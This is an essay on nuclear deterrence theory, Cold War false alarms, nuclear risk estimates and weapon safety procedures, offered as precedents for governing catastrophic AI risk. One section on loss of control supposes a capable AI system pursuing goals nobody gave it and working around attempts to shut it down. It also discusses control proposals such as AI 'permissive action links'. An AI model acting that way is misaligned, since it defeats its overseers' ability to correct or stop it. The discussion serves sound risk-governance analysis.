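# Nuclear deterrence and nuclear safety procedures as precedents for managing catastrophic AI risk

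## How nuclear deterrence works, and which AI risks it is compared with

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. It became central to relations between the great powers after 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and ended the American monopoly. Governments also adopted devices and procedures to keep weapons from going off by mistake, and made agreements with their enemies to limit arsenals and to talk in a crisis. No nuclear war has followed, for reasons that historians still dispute, but the weapons still exist and could still be used.

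Researchers have studied whether arrangements that contained the nuclear danger without ending it could do the same for artificial intelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to the nuclear case for lessons about AI. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Hatz accepts the difference but thinks the comparison is still useful, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Which nuclear policies are worth borrowing depends on how deterrence works and which dangers it did not address.

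### Threats and the arithmetic behind them

A government can deter an attacker by punishment, which means threatening to retaliate, or by denial, which means convincing the attacker that the attack will fail. In practice the two often overlap. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) gives the example of Cold War Western Europe, where NATO had fewer ground troops than the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and so relied on American nuclear forces both to defeat an invasion and to punish one.

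Making an adversary act is harder than deterring it. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, coined the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make somebody do something, or stop what they are already doing. Deterrence can be as simple as laying a minefield and waiting, but compellence usually requires starting something painful and continuing until the other side gives way. It also requires a deadline and a clear idea of how much compliance is enough, because a demand to "go back" doesn't specify how far. Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies in which compellence succeeded only about 35% of the time. The distinction matters for AI because a threat meant to halt a project that a rival has already begun is at least partly compellence, even if it is described as deterrence.

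Either kind of threat must also come with a promise. Schelling observed that "one more step and I shoot" gives the other person a reason to stop only if stopping prevents the shot.

The basic condition for deterrence fits on one line. Let B be what the attacker expects to gain, C the cost that retaliation would impose, and p the chance, in the attacker's own estimate, that retaliation will come. The threat deters when

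p × C > B

Suppose B is 10 and C is 1,000. Any chance of retaliation above 1% is then enough to deter the attacker, since 1% of 1,000 is 10. A defender whose conventional forces could inflict a loss of only 20 would have to persuade the attacker that retaliation was more likely than not. A nuclear threat can therefore deter an attacker who doubts it would be carried out, as long as the attacker cannot safely rule it out.

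Denial deters by lowering the attacker's expected gain. If good defences leave the attacker one chance in five of success, the expected gain drops from 10 to 2, and a chance of retaliation just above 0.2% is enough to deter it. Schaub (2009) gives the general rule that the threat must push the expected value of defiance below the expected value of compliance. Unlike the one-line condition, this rule accounts for what the attacker may lose by holding back. If an attacker expects to lose 500 by waiting, perhaps because it believes an attack on itself is coming, then striking without retaliation would leave it 510 better off than waiting, and the threshold for the chance of retaliation rises from 1% to 51%.

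Nobody can measure these quantities, and leaders often misjudge each other, so the condition is more useful for understanding what must be true for a threat to work than for predicting whether it will.

### From Brodie to mutual assured destruction

Soon after Hiroshima, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. A state gains very little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before losing its own. Brodie thought that even uncertain retaliation could deter an attack, as long as there was a good chance of it or the aggressor believed there was. He concluded that the chief purpose of the military had until then been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must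 be to avert them."

Brodie considered guaranteed retaliation the first step in any American security programme. He also assumed that the victim would know who had attacked, which was reasonable for atomic bombs in a world with two or three great powers but is less reasonable for sabotage through computer networks.

By the late 1950s many commentators thought that a country with nuclear weapons could be sure of retaliating if attacked. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, each with its missile, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. Wohlstetter (1958) objected that the ten bombers would first have to survive the attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the research organisation RAND that *Foreign Affairs* printed in 1959, he put the chance of one surviving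 at about one in a million, even if the Americans dispersed them to ten separate points and put them in very strong shelters.

Deterrence therefore depends on the force that would remain after an enemy attack. Wohlstetter listed six obstacles, all of which a retaliatory force must clear. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, get a decision to retaliate made and transmitted, reach enemy territory, penetrate air defences, and destroy targets that may have shelters of their own. If a force had an even chance at each of the five wartime obstacles, its chance of clearing them all would be about 3%, and an enemy could lower that further by choosing when to attack. Wohlstetter also doubted that C was as large as people assumed. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered.

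A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. When two sides can each destroy the other this way, the result is mutual assured destruction (MAD). In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) stressed that this condition differs from equality of arms. Two gunfighters in a Western are equally able to kill each other, but whoever shoots first lives. The balance is stable only if each is sure of living long enough to shoot back.

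By this reasoning, a missile that can hit only cities is stabilising, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. Missiles accurate enough to destroy the enemy's missiles are dangerous to both sides, and so is a very good missile defence. The nuclear powers have mostly responded by hiding and hardening their weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment noted that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker that found all but one of the submarines would therefore probably gain nothing.

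### Brinkmanship, surprise and small wars

MAD discourages all-out war, but it also makes a threat to start one over Berlin or a small island hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicide. Schelling's answer was that a state can credibly threaten to create a risk of war even when it can't credibly threaten war itself. For example, a man in a rowing boat won't persuade his companion to row by threatening to drown them both, but he may succeed if he starts rocking the boat, because it could then capsize even if he doesn't intend it to.

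He defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", where the state creating the risk does not fully control it. He pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where even a careful climber may fall and drag down the other climber on the rope. The danger comes from false alarms, panicky subordinates, muddled communications and whatever else governments cannot fully control in a crisis. It also grows the longer a confrontation lasts. A 1% risk of catastrophe each week adds up to nearly 10% over ten weeks and about 41% over a year. Surviving one confrontation is weak evidence that it was safe. Winter-Levy says these contests depend more on a "balance of nerves" than on a balance of power, because the side that cares more about the outcome, and will run the greater risk for it, tends to prevail.

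Fear alone might also start a war that neither side wants. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could fall victim to each other's suspicions. He gave the example of a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot out of the same fear.

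The simplest model in Schelling's treatment gives peace a value of 1 to each player and simultaneous attack a value of 0. A successful surprise attack brings the attacker h and costs the victim h. Each player also has a known probability P of attacking for no good reason, through madness or error. Striking first is then worth (1 − P) × h, and holding back is worth (1 − P) − P × h. Holding back is the better choice as long as

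P < 1 − h

If h is 0.5 and the chance of a mad attack is 20%, holding back is worth 0.7 and striking 0.4, so both players keep the peace. At 60% the values are 0.1 and 0.2, and both attack at once. In this version, mutual fear changes nothing until the chance passes the threshold, when war becomes certain, so there is no gradual spiral. The model also shows why Wohlstetter's concern with whether forces would survive an attack mattered so much. Well-protected weapons reduce h, the gain from a surprise attack, and if h falls to 0.1, both players keep the peace even when the chance of a mad attack is almost 90%.

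A spiral does appear once the players depend on imperfect warning systems. A player that fears attack will demand less evidence before it fires, so it will more often mistake something harmless, such as seagulls, for bombers. Its rival sees the greater danger of a mistaken attack and also demands less evidence before firing. In one symmetrical case, the best agreement the two players can make is to have no warning systems at all. No government would accept that, but it shows how a precaution that is sensible for one side can leave both worse off.

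If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may also feel free to start a smaller war. This is the stability-instability paradox, usually credited to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* applies a framework that includes the paradox to NATO. Suppose a strip of territory is worth 2 to the attacker and nuclear retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is below 0.2%, and the attacker may well believe it is, since the defender would be destroying itself over a strip of territory. An aggressor can also advance in steps, each too small to justify a response. Schelling compared the tactic to a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with his feet in it and is soon wading.

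It is less clear how far the paradox holds. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought a war in 2025, and Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India attacked infrastructure connected with nuclear weapons during the war. But every small war between nuclear powers is also a step down Schelling's slope, and knowing this restrains leaders. Theory does not settle whether this restraint is stronger than the effect the paradox describes.

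### What deterrence does not address

Deterrence assumes that someone is in control of the weapons and weighs gains against losses. Wohlstetter wrote that "a deterrent strategy is aimed at a rational enemy" and that war might still occur despite it.

Threats cannot prevent an accidental detonation, because nobody decides to cause one. A false warning is worse, because a leader who believes that enemy missiles are already in the air may see little reason to hold back, and may therefore start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent. An officer or thief who uses a weapon without authorisation bypasses the leaders whom the threat was supposed to influence, so states have had to rely on other safeguards, such as coded locks. Deterrence can even add to these dangers. Wohlstetter acknowledged that measures to protect a retaliatory force, including higher alert and wider dispersal, also raise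 the risk of an unintended war. The subject attracted little open analysis, and Schelling (1960) complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that novelists had been more explicit in print than analysts about how an accidental war might begin.

C is small for some groups and rulers. A group without territory offers little to retaliate against, and a ruler facing overthrow may already expect to lose everything. Brodie could not rule out the return of "irresponsible or desperate men" to power in strong states, but he hoped that at least their military supporters would still be able to weigh the consequences.

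### Three AI risks and their nuclear counterparts

The comparison with AI has become more pressing because of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the projects that build them. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, reports that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up development so much that no one could understand or control the results. The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

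One of the AI catastrophes people fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. It most resembles a nuclear accident or an unauthorised launch, because no government has chosen the outcome. Threats of retaliation can therefore reduce the risk only indirectly, by giving governments and companies a reason to be careful beforehand. The comparison is imperfect because a capable AI system, unlike a faulty warhead, might pursue a goal that nobody gave it and work around attempts to shut it down. In that respect it is more like a disloyal officer than a defective bomb. Hatz's review mentions a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded locks on nuclear weapons. How useful such locks would be depends largely on which of these two comparisons is more accurate.

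Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on essential infrastructure. Its nuclear counterparts are terrorism and the spread of weapons to reckless governments. The threat of punishment does little to deter people who expect to die or stay hidden, so the nuclear powers have relied heavily on denial, above all by guarding fissile material, the uranium and plutonium needed to build a bomb. Hatz reviews several proposals to treat advanced computer chips in the same way and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Chips are physical objects made by a few firms, whereas weights are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original.

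The remaining fear is that one state or group will gain enough power through AI to impose its will on everyone else. Discussions of this risk often focus on superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the White House has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI.) The risk resembles the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and a first strike so complete that no retaliation follows. Brodie thought a concealed monopoly of atomic bombs one of the most disastrous situations imaginable. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue that even a large lead in AI will not let one nuclear power dominate another as long as second-strike forces survive. It might if AI made it possible to find those forces or cut them off from their commanders.

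Deterrence theory has most to offer on this third fear, because the actors are governments with a great deal to lose. It also gives a reason for worry, because a state that expects a rival's success to be permanent will see waiting as very harmful, which is what raised the threshold from 1% to 51% in the earlier example. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous and investment in safety can increase the risk by encouraging faster deployment of immature systems. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

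Nuclear history has fewer precedents for a company or faction gaining such power inside its own country. Governments have owned every nuclear arsenal so far, while private firms build most frontier AI.

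## Whether deterrence or luck prevented nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other. Deterrence theory predicts this outcome, but other explanations also fit. The great powers may have had little wish to fight after 1945, even without nuclear weapons, or they may have come close to nuclear war several times and avoided it by chance. Anyone who wants to deter dangerous AI projects in a similar way needs some idea of which explanation is right, because nuclear deterrence would be a bad policy to copy if it was luck that prevented nuclear war.

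### Three explanations of the long peace

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make war rarer. Leaders have often started wars because they expected to win quickly, and before 1945 a leader who was wrong could still hope to negotiate a way out. Waltz argued that leaders facing a nuclear-armed country don't need to estimate who would win, because even a reckless or badly informed ruler can understand that a handful of warheads that survived an attack could destroy the attacker's main cities. He concluded that small arsenals deter nearly as well as large ones.

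China is a common example. According to the political science website Good Authority, both superpowers considered attacking China to stop Mao Zedong from getting the bomb, because they thought him aggressive and fanatical, yet China's foreign policy arguably became more cautious after it got the bomb. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, when both had nuclear weapons. Waltz's critics can cite this fighting as evidence against him, though his supporters can reply that it stayed small.

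In *The Long Peace* (1986), the historian John Lewis Gaddis gave nuclear weapons only part of the credit for the peace between the superpowers. He thought that a world of two blocs was relatively simple to manage, and that the superpowers had few quarrels over trade or territory because they were far apart and barely depended on each other. Spy satellites let each side count the other's missiles, and both respected some unwritten rules, such as leaving the other's sphere of influence alone. Nuclear weapons also made leaders more cautious, which a group of Harvard scholars had called the "crystal ball effect" in 1983. The leaders who went to war in August 1914 might have held back if they could have seen Europe in 1918, and leaders since Hiroshima have had a fair idea of what a nuclear war would look like.

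John Mueller, another political scientist, argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that leaders did not need the bomb to see this, because they had already learned from the Second World War how destructive a major war is. That war's main winners were broadly content with what they held in 1945, and Soviet leaders expected communism to spread more by revolution and subversion than by an invasion of Western Europe. They also knew how much the United States could produce once it mobilised. Mueller compared a nuclear war to a jump from a fiftieth-floor window and a conventional world war to a jump from the fifth floor. The first is worse, but anyone reasonably satisfied with life will avoid both. To apply the condition for deterrence given earlier, suppose an attacker expects to gain 10 but would lose 500 in another world war. If nuclear weapons raise that loss to 1,000,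 the chance of retaliation needed for deterrence falls from 2% to 1%, which hardly matters if retaliation is nearly certain.

One objection is that the memory of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller answered that the Second World War in Europe depended on Hitler, who was unusually willing to gamble. Robert Jervis replied to Mueller in 1988 that a country can win a conventional war and come out fairly intact, as the United States did in 1945, but that battlefield victory does not protect a country from nuclear retaliation. Wohlstetter's point about the Soviet recovery after 1945 supports Jervis, since it suggests that a ruler might regard even enormous conventional losses as bearable.

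People who stress luck usually accept that leaders feared nuclear war, but doubt how well those leaders controlled events. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, said late in life that luck had prevented nuclear war. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), guesses that a nuclear war is most likely to begin by accident or misunderstanding. He credits two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, with decisions without which "we might already have had a global nuclear war". The political scientist Scott Sagan, who also studied nuclear weapons accidents, objected to Waltz that large organisations manage arsenals and make mistakes a rational state would not.

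Luck and deterrence are partly compatible explanations, because deterrence may have kept governments from choosing to start a nuclear war even if luck kept a faulty computer or a frightened captain from starting one.

### Comparisons between pairs of states

Waltz's and Mueller's theories both predict peace between the superpowers, so we cannot tell from that peace which theory is right. Political scientists have tried to find better evidence by comparing many pairs of countries.

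In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) estimated the odds of military disputes and wars between pairs of states in which neither, one or both had nuclear weapons. The odds of war were much lower when both states had them. When only one did, both disputes and wars were more likely. Rauchhaus also found more risk-taking in lesser disputes between nuclear-armed states, which he read as support for the stability-instability paradox.

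Rauchhaus estimated that two nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2015) disputed this figure in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. In an earlier account of their work, Bell and Miller (2013) explain that they reproduced the original results from Rauchhaus's data and code, then traced the size of the effect to a computational error. Estimates that large usually appear when a data set contains no wars in one category. The best-fitting effect is then infinite, and the software stops at whatever huge number it has reached.

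Bell and Miller used a method they considered more suitable and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than non-nuclear pairs. They also did not find more low-level fighting between nuclear-armed states after accounting for how often those states had fought before getting nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states were more likely to have minor conflicts, but not wars, with states that lacked nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller think this is because a new nuclear power widens its interests and gets into disputes with countries it had not fought before. They found little sign that such states rely on nuclear weapons for protection while provoking stronger opponents.

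There is very little evidence either way, so a result that is "not significant" does not mean that nuclear weapons have no effect. By 2000, all pairs of nuclear-armed states had coexisted for a combined total of only about 700 years. Suppose that an ordinary pair of states starts a war once in 5,000 years. Even if nuclear weapons made no difference, one would then expect 0.14 wars in those 700 years, and would see none 87% of the time. A higher starting rate for bitter rivals like the United States and the Soviet Union would make their peace stronger evidence that nuclear weapons prevented war, but nobody knows what that rate should be. Bell and Miller also point out that most nuclear powers are far apart and that great powers have good reasons to avoid even a conventional war with each other, which is close to Mueller's argument.

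Results differ for other measures of conflict. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, studied every international crisis from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were slower to turn to violence, although crises were about as common. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies gave mixed results because they ignored indirect conflict. In their data, two nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. If so, some of the violence that nuclear weapons prevented between the superpowers may have moved to other countries.

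Most of this work predates the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, describes it as the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. Perry World House (2026) notes that it escalated quickly to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan and ended within days. Nuclear weapons evidently did not deter the two governments from fighting, though fear of further escalation may have helped them stop.

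### Five alarms

The evidence that luck prevented nuclear war comes from episodes in which somebody believed, or had reason to believe, that a nuclear attack was under way. Studies of wars provide little evidence about luck because none of these episodes led to war.

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers located the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small practice charges to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had sent Moscow a note explaining the signal, but the note seems never to have reached the crew. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down, and parts of it were hotter than 45°C. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain decided that war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov,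 the submarine brigade's chief of staff, could easily have been on one of the other three submarines in the group, but he was on B-59 and helped to calm the captain, and the boat surfaced.

Orlov told this story decades later, and other Soviet submarine commanders have disputed it. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came just after the boat surfaced. American aircraft flew over and fired near it, and the captain could have taken this for an attack and dived before finding out whether it was one. In both accounts, the men on the submarine had to guess whether a war had started.

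The next two alarms came from American computers. On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a large Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers then checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch, and cancelled the alarm after about six minutes. The screens had shown a training scenario that had got into the live system. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) attributes this to an operator's mistake. The Air Force later built a separate site for such tests.

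On 3 June 1980 the displays showed incoming missiles again, but the numbers kept changing and different command posts saw different totals. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the sensors, which once more showed nothing. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a failed computer chip that cost less than a dollar. The system continually sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had been changing some of the zeros to twos. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was about to wake the president during one of these alarms when he learned in another call that it was false. Historians disagree about whether that happened in 1979 or 1980.

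Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite early-warning system registered a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the information highly reliable. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered as the flare of rocket engines.

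Such alarms continued after the Cold War. On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind their defences before a larger attack. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks in advance, but nobody had told the radar crews. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who opened the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

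Smaller alarms were common. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* counts 1,152 false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week, although duty officers presumably dismissed most of them routinely. It also describes an alarm on 5 October 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and a warning system reported an attack on the United States with 99.9% certainty.

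### How close the close calls were

These incidents may have been less close to nuclear war than they seem, because the person who stopped an alarm was often not the last barrier. Petrov could not launch anything himself. Had he reported the warning as genuine, senior officers would still have had to believe it, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order an attack over five reported missiles that radar could not confirm. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet military would probably have waited for firmer evidence. Others doubt that Yeltsin, who was on good terms with Washington in 1995, ever seriously considered firing. It is hard to credit luck for ending the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, because officers followed procedure and checked the displays against independent sensors.

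Historians disagree most about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised the steps towards using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet aircraft in Eastern Europe went on higher alert. An American intelligence advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without realising it. Simon Miles later used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries and found little evidence that Soviet leaders feared an imminent attack. If Miles is right, this famous near miss was mostly a story that Western officials told each other afterwards. The disagreement persists partly because important Soviet records are still closed.

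Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* sorts the possible routes to escalation in the Cuban crisis into incomplete information, inappropriate acts by subordinates and missteps, and says one can argue for using them as evidence of how likely deterrence is to fail. But a stopped alarm is evidence both that something went wrong and that something else caught it, so estimating the risk from a list of alarms requires estimating how often they would not have been caught. If each of the five alarms had a 10% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war was about 59%, compared with about 95% if each had a 1% chance.

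A false alarm is also easier to dismiss in a quiet year than in a crisis, when leaders half expect an attack. Petrov's alarm came at a tense time, but not during a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when, as Bunn notes, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at one in three. None of the other four alarms coincided with a crisis that serious either, and this timing may be the luckiest part of the record.

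### Estimates of the risk

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, borrowed a method that engineers use for rare disasters. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, split the path to war into four steps: an event that could cause a crisis over Cuba, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. He found three such events in 50 years, which is 6% a year. A news article about his work, *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), lists them as the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Hellman took the chance that such an event produces a major crisis to be 33%, and the chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use to be between 10% and 50%. Multiplying these together gives

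0.06 × 0.33 × (0.1 to 0.5) ≈ 0.2% to 1% a year

for the use of a nuclear weapon after a crisis of this type. The risk of full-scale war by this route is lower, since the first use might not escalate, but Hellman left out every crisis that had nothing to do with Cuba. The method makes the assumptions easy to see, and some of them are weak. Only one of the three events led to a major crisis, so the 33% rests on a single case.

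In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk of nuclear disaster before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, or about 1.2% a year, and the risk during the war to playing it every year. At the higher rate, the chance of getting through the first four years of the war without disaster would have been 48%, so the fact that none occurred is only weak evidence that he was wrong.

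*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models one route in more detail: an American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm. It uses fault trees, diagrams that trace which combinations of failures lead to a disaster, and assumes that the failures occur at random at some average rate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a serious false alarm occurs once every five years and has a 0.1% chance of causing a launch in normal times but a 2% chance during a crisis. If crises take up 2% of the time, the total risk is about 0.03% a year, and nearly 30% of it comes from crises. The result depends heavily on the chance that a leader would believe a false alarm, which nobody can observe.

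The other approach is to ask people for their estimates. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of experts so far, which asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting world events). Members of the American public said 10%. The paper also collects earlier surveys, including one that Senator Richard Lugar's office ran in 2005 and a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks in which only 12 specialists answered the nuclear question. The tournament remains influential. A Lancet commission on threats to health drew on its forecasts in October 2026, according to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026).

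| Source | Event | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Nuclear use after a Cuba-type crisis | 0.2% to 1% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity | about 0.11% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Same | 0.05% to 0.06% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | about 0.25% |
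| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Same | about 0.05% |

The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions, and a single nuclear explosion is more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. But superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts even on identical questions, and it is hard to say which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events that happen often enough to check their accuracy, unlike nuclear war. The experts know more about the weapons, but they may have chosen their careers because they were already worried about nuclear war.

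The median participant in Williams and colleagues' study did not change their forecast when asked to suppose that submarines carrying nuclear missiles had become easier to detect. This fits poorly with deterrence theory. By Wohlstetter's reasoning, easier detection should matter a great deal, because those submarines are the forces most likely to survive a first strike. Perhaps the participants thought that no realistic improvement in detection would threaten enough submarines, or perhaps they were not reasoning this way at all.

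Median estimates also don't show how much people disagree. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops where 36 experts and forecasters studied hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of escalation from one stage to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis involving China, their estimates of the chance of such an attack differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once every second, the most pessimistic estimate implied an all-out war after about eleven seconds, and the most optimistic implied one after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Participants' expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was.

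Opinion can also shift quickly. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists, 78% expected no use of nuclear weapons in the next ten years, up from 52% a year earlier. The danger itself is unlikely to have changed that much during 2025.

Governments still act on such judgements. The Carnegie Endowment cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that American intelligence agencies in 2022 saw a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. Bunn links the same percentage to a threat to Crimea. The fear apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow, and it made Washington more reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

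### What 77 years without nuclear war can tell us

It is tempting to skip all this and point to the record. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and by 2026 they and their successors had gone 77 years without a nuclear war. If the risk is the same every year and equal to r, the chance of such a run is

(1 − r)^77

If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of having avoided one so far would be about 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 93%. The record is only about twice as likely at the lower rate, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now favour 0.1% by two to one. That still leaves a one-in-three chance that the risk is 1% a year, which would mean about a 55% chance of nuclear war during an 80-year lifetime.

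The record of 77 years without nuclear war is evidence against a very high annual risk. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance of going that long without one would be only about 2%. But the record barely helps distinguish between very low risks, since 77 years without nuclear war would be very likely at either 0.1% or 0.01% a year. It would take about 330 years without nuclear war to favour an annual risk of 0.1% over 1% by twenty to one.

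The risk has surely not been constant, either. If Kennedy's estimate is right and the Cuban crisis carried a one-in-three chance of war, while every other year carried 0.1%, the chance of reaching 2026 without a war is about 62%. The record is therefore compatible with a world that was safe nearly all the time and extremely dangerous for two weeks. Waltz and Mueller both thought the risk was low but disagreed about why, and the record fits both explanations.

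A further objection to using the record at all is that only survivors can examine it. If every nuclear war killed everyone, anyone examining the record would find no such war, however high the risk had been, and the two-to-one advantage of the lower figure would disappear. But most nuclear wars would leave survivors, whose record would include the war. Suppose that half of all possible nuclear wars would leave nobody to examine the record. Among the histories that still contain someone to examine it, the share without a war is then about 63% at a risk of 1% a year and 96% at 0.1%, so the advantage of the lower figure falls from two to one to about one and a half to one.

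Philosophers disagree about whether even the extreme version of the objection is sound. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but it still seems reasonable to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, people alive after 77 years of nuclear weapons may take their survival as some evidence that the danger was low.

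The historical record is weak evidence for either side. Another ten years without nuclear war would raise the odds that the annual risk is 0.1% rather than 1% by only about 9%. We could learn more if Russia opened its archives on 1983 and 1995, which might show what Petrov's superiors and the people around Yeltsin were prepared to do.

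## Devices and procedures against nuclear accidents and unauthorised use

During the Cold War, governments kept thousands of complete nuclear weapons on bombers, missiles and ships so that they could retaliate at any time. These weapons could burn, fall from aircraft or be taken by unauthorised people. To reduce these dangers, governments relied on safety devices and on rules for the people who handled the weapons. Nearly all the public evidence about how well these measures worked comes from the United States, because the Soviet Union published very little about its accidents.

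### The always/never requirement

A nuclear weapon should always work when its use is properly ordered and never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan wrote that American leaders had asked their military commands "to do the impossible".

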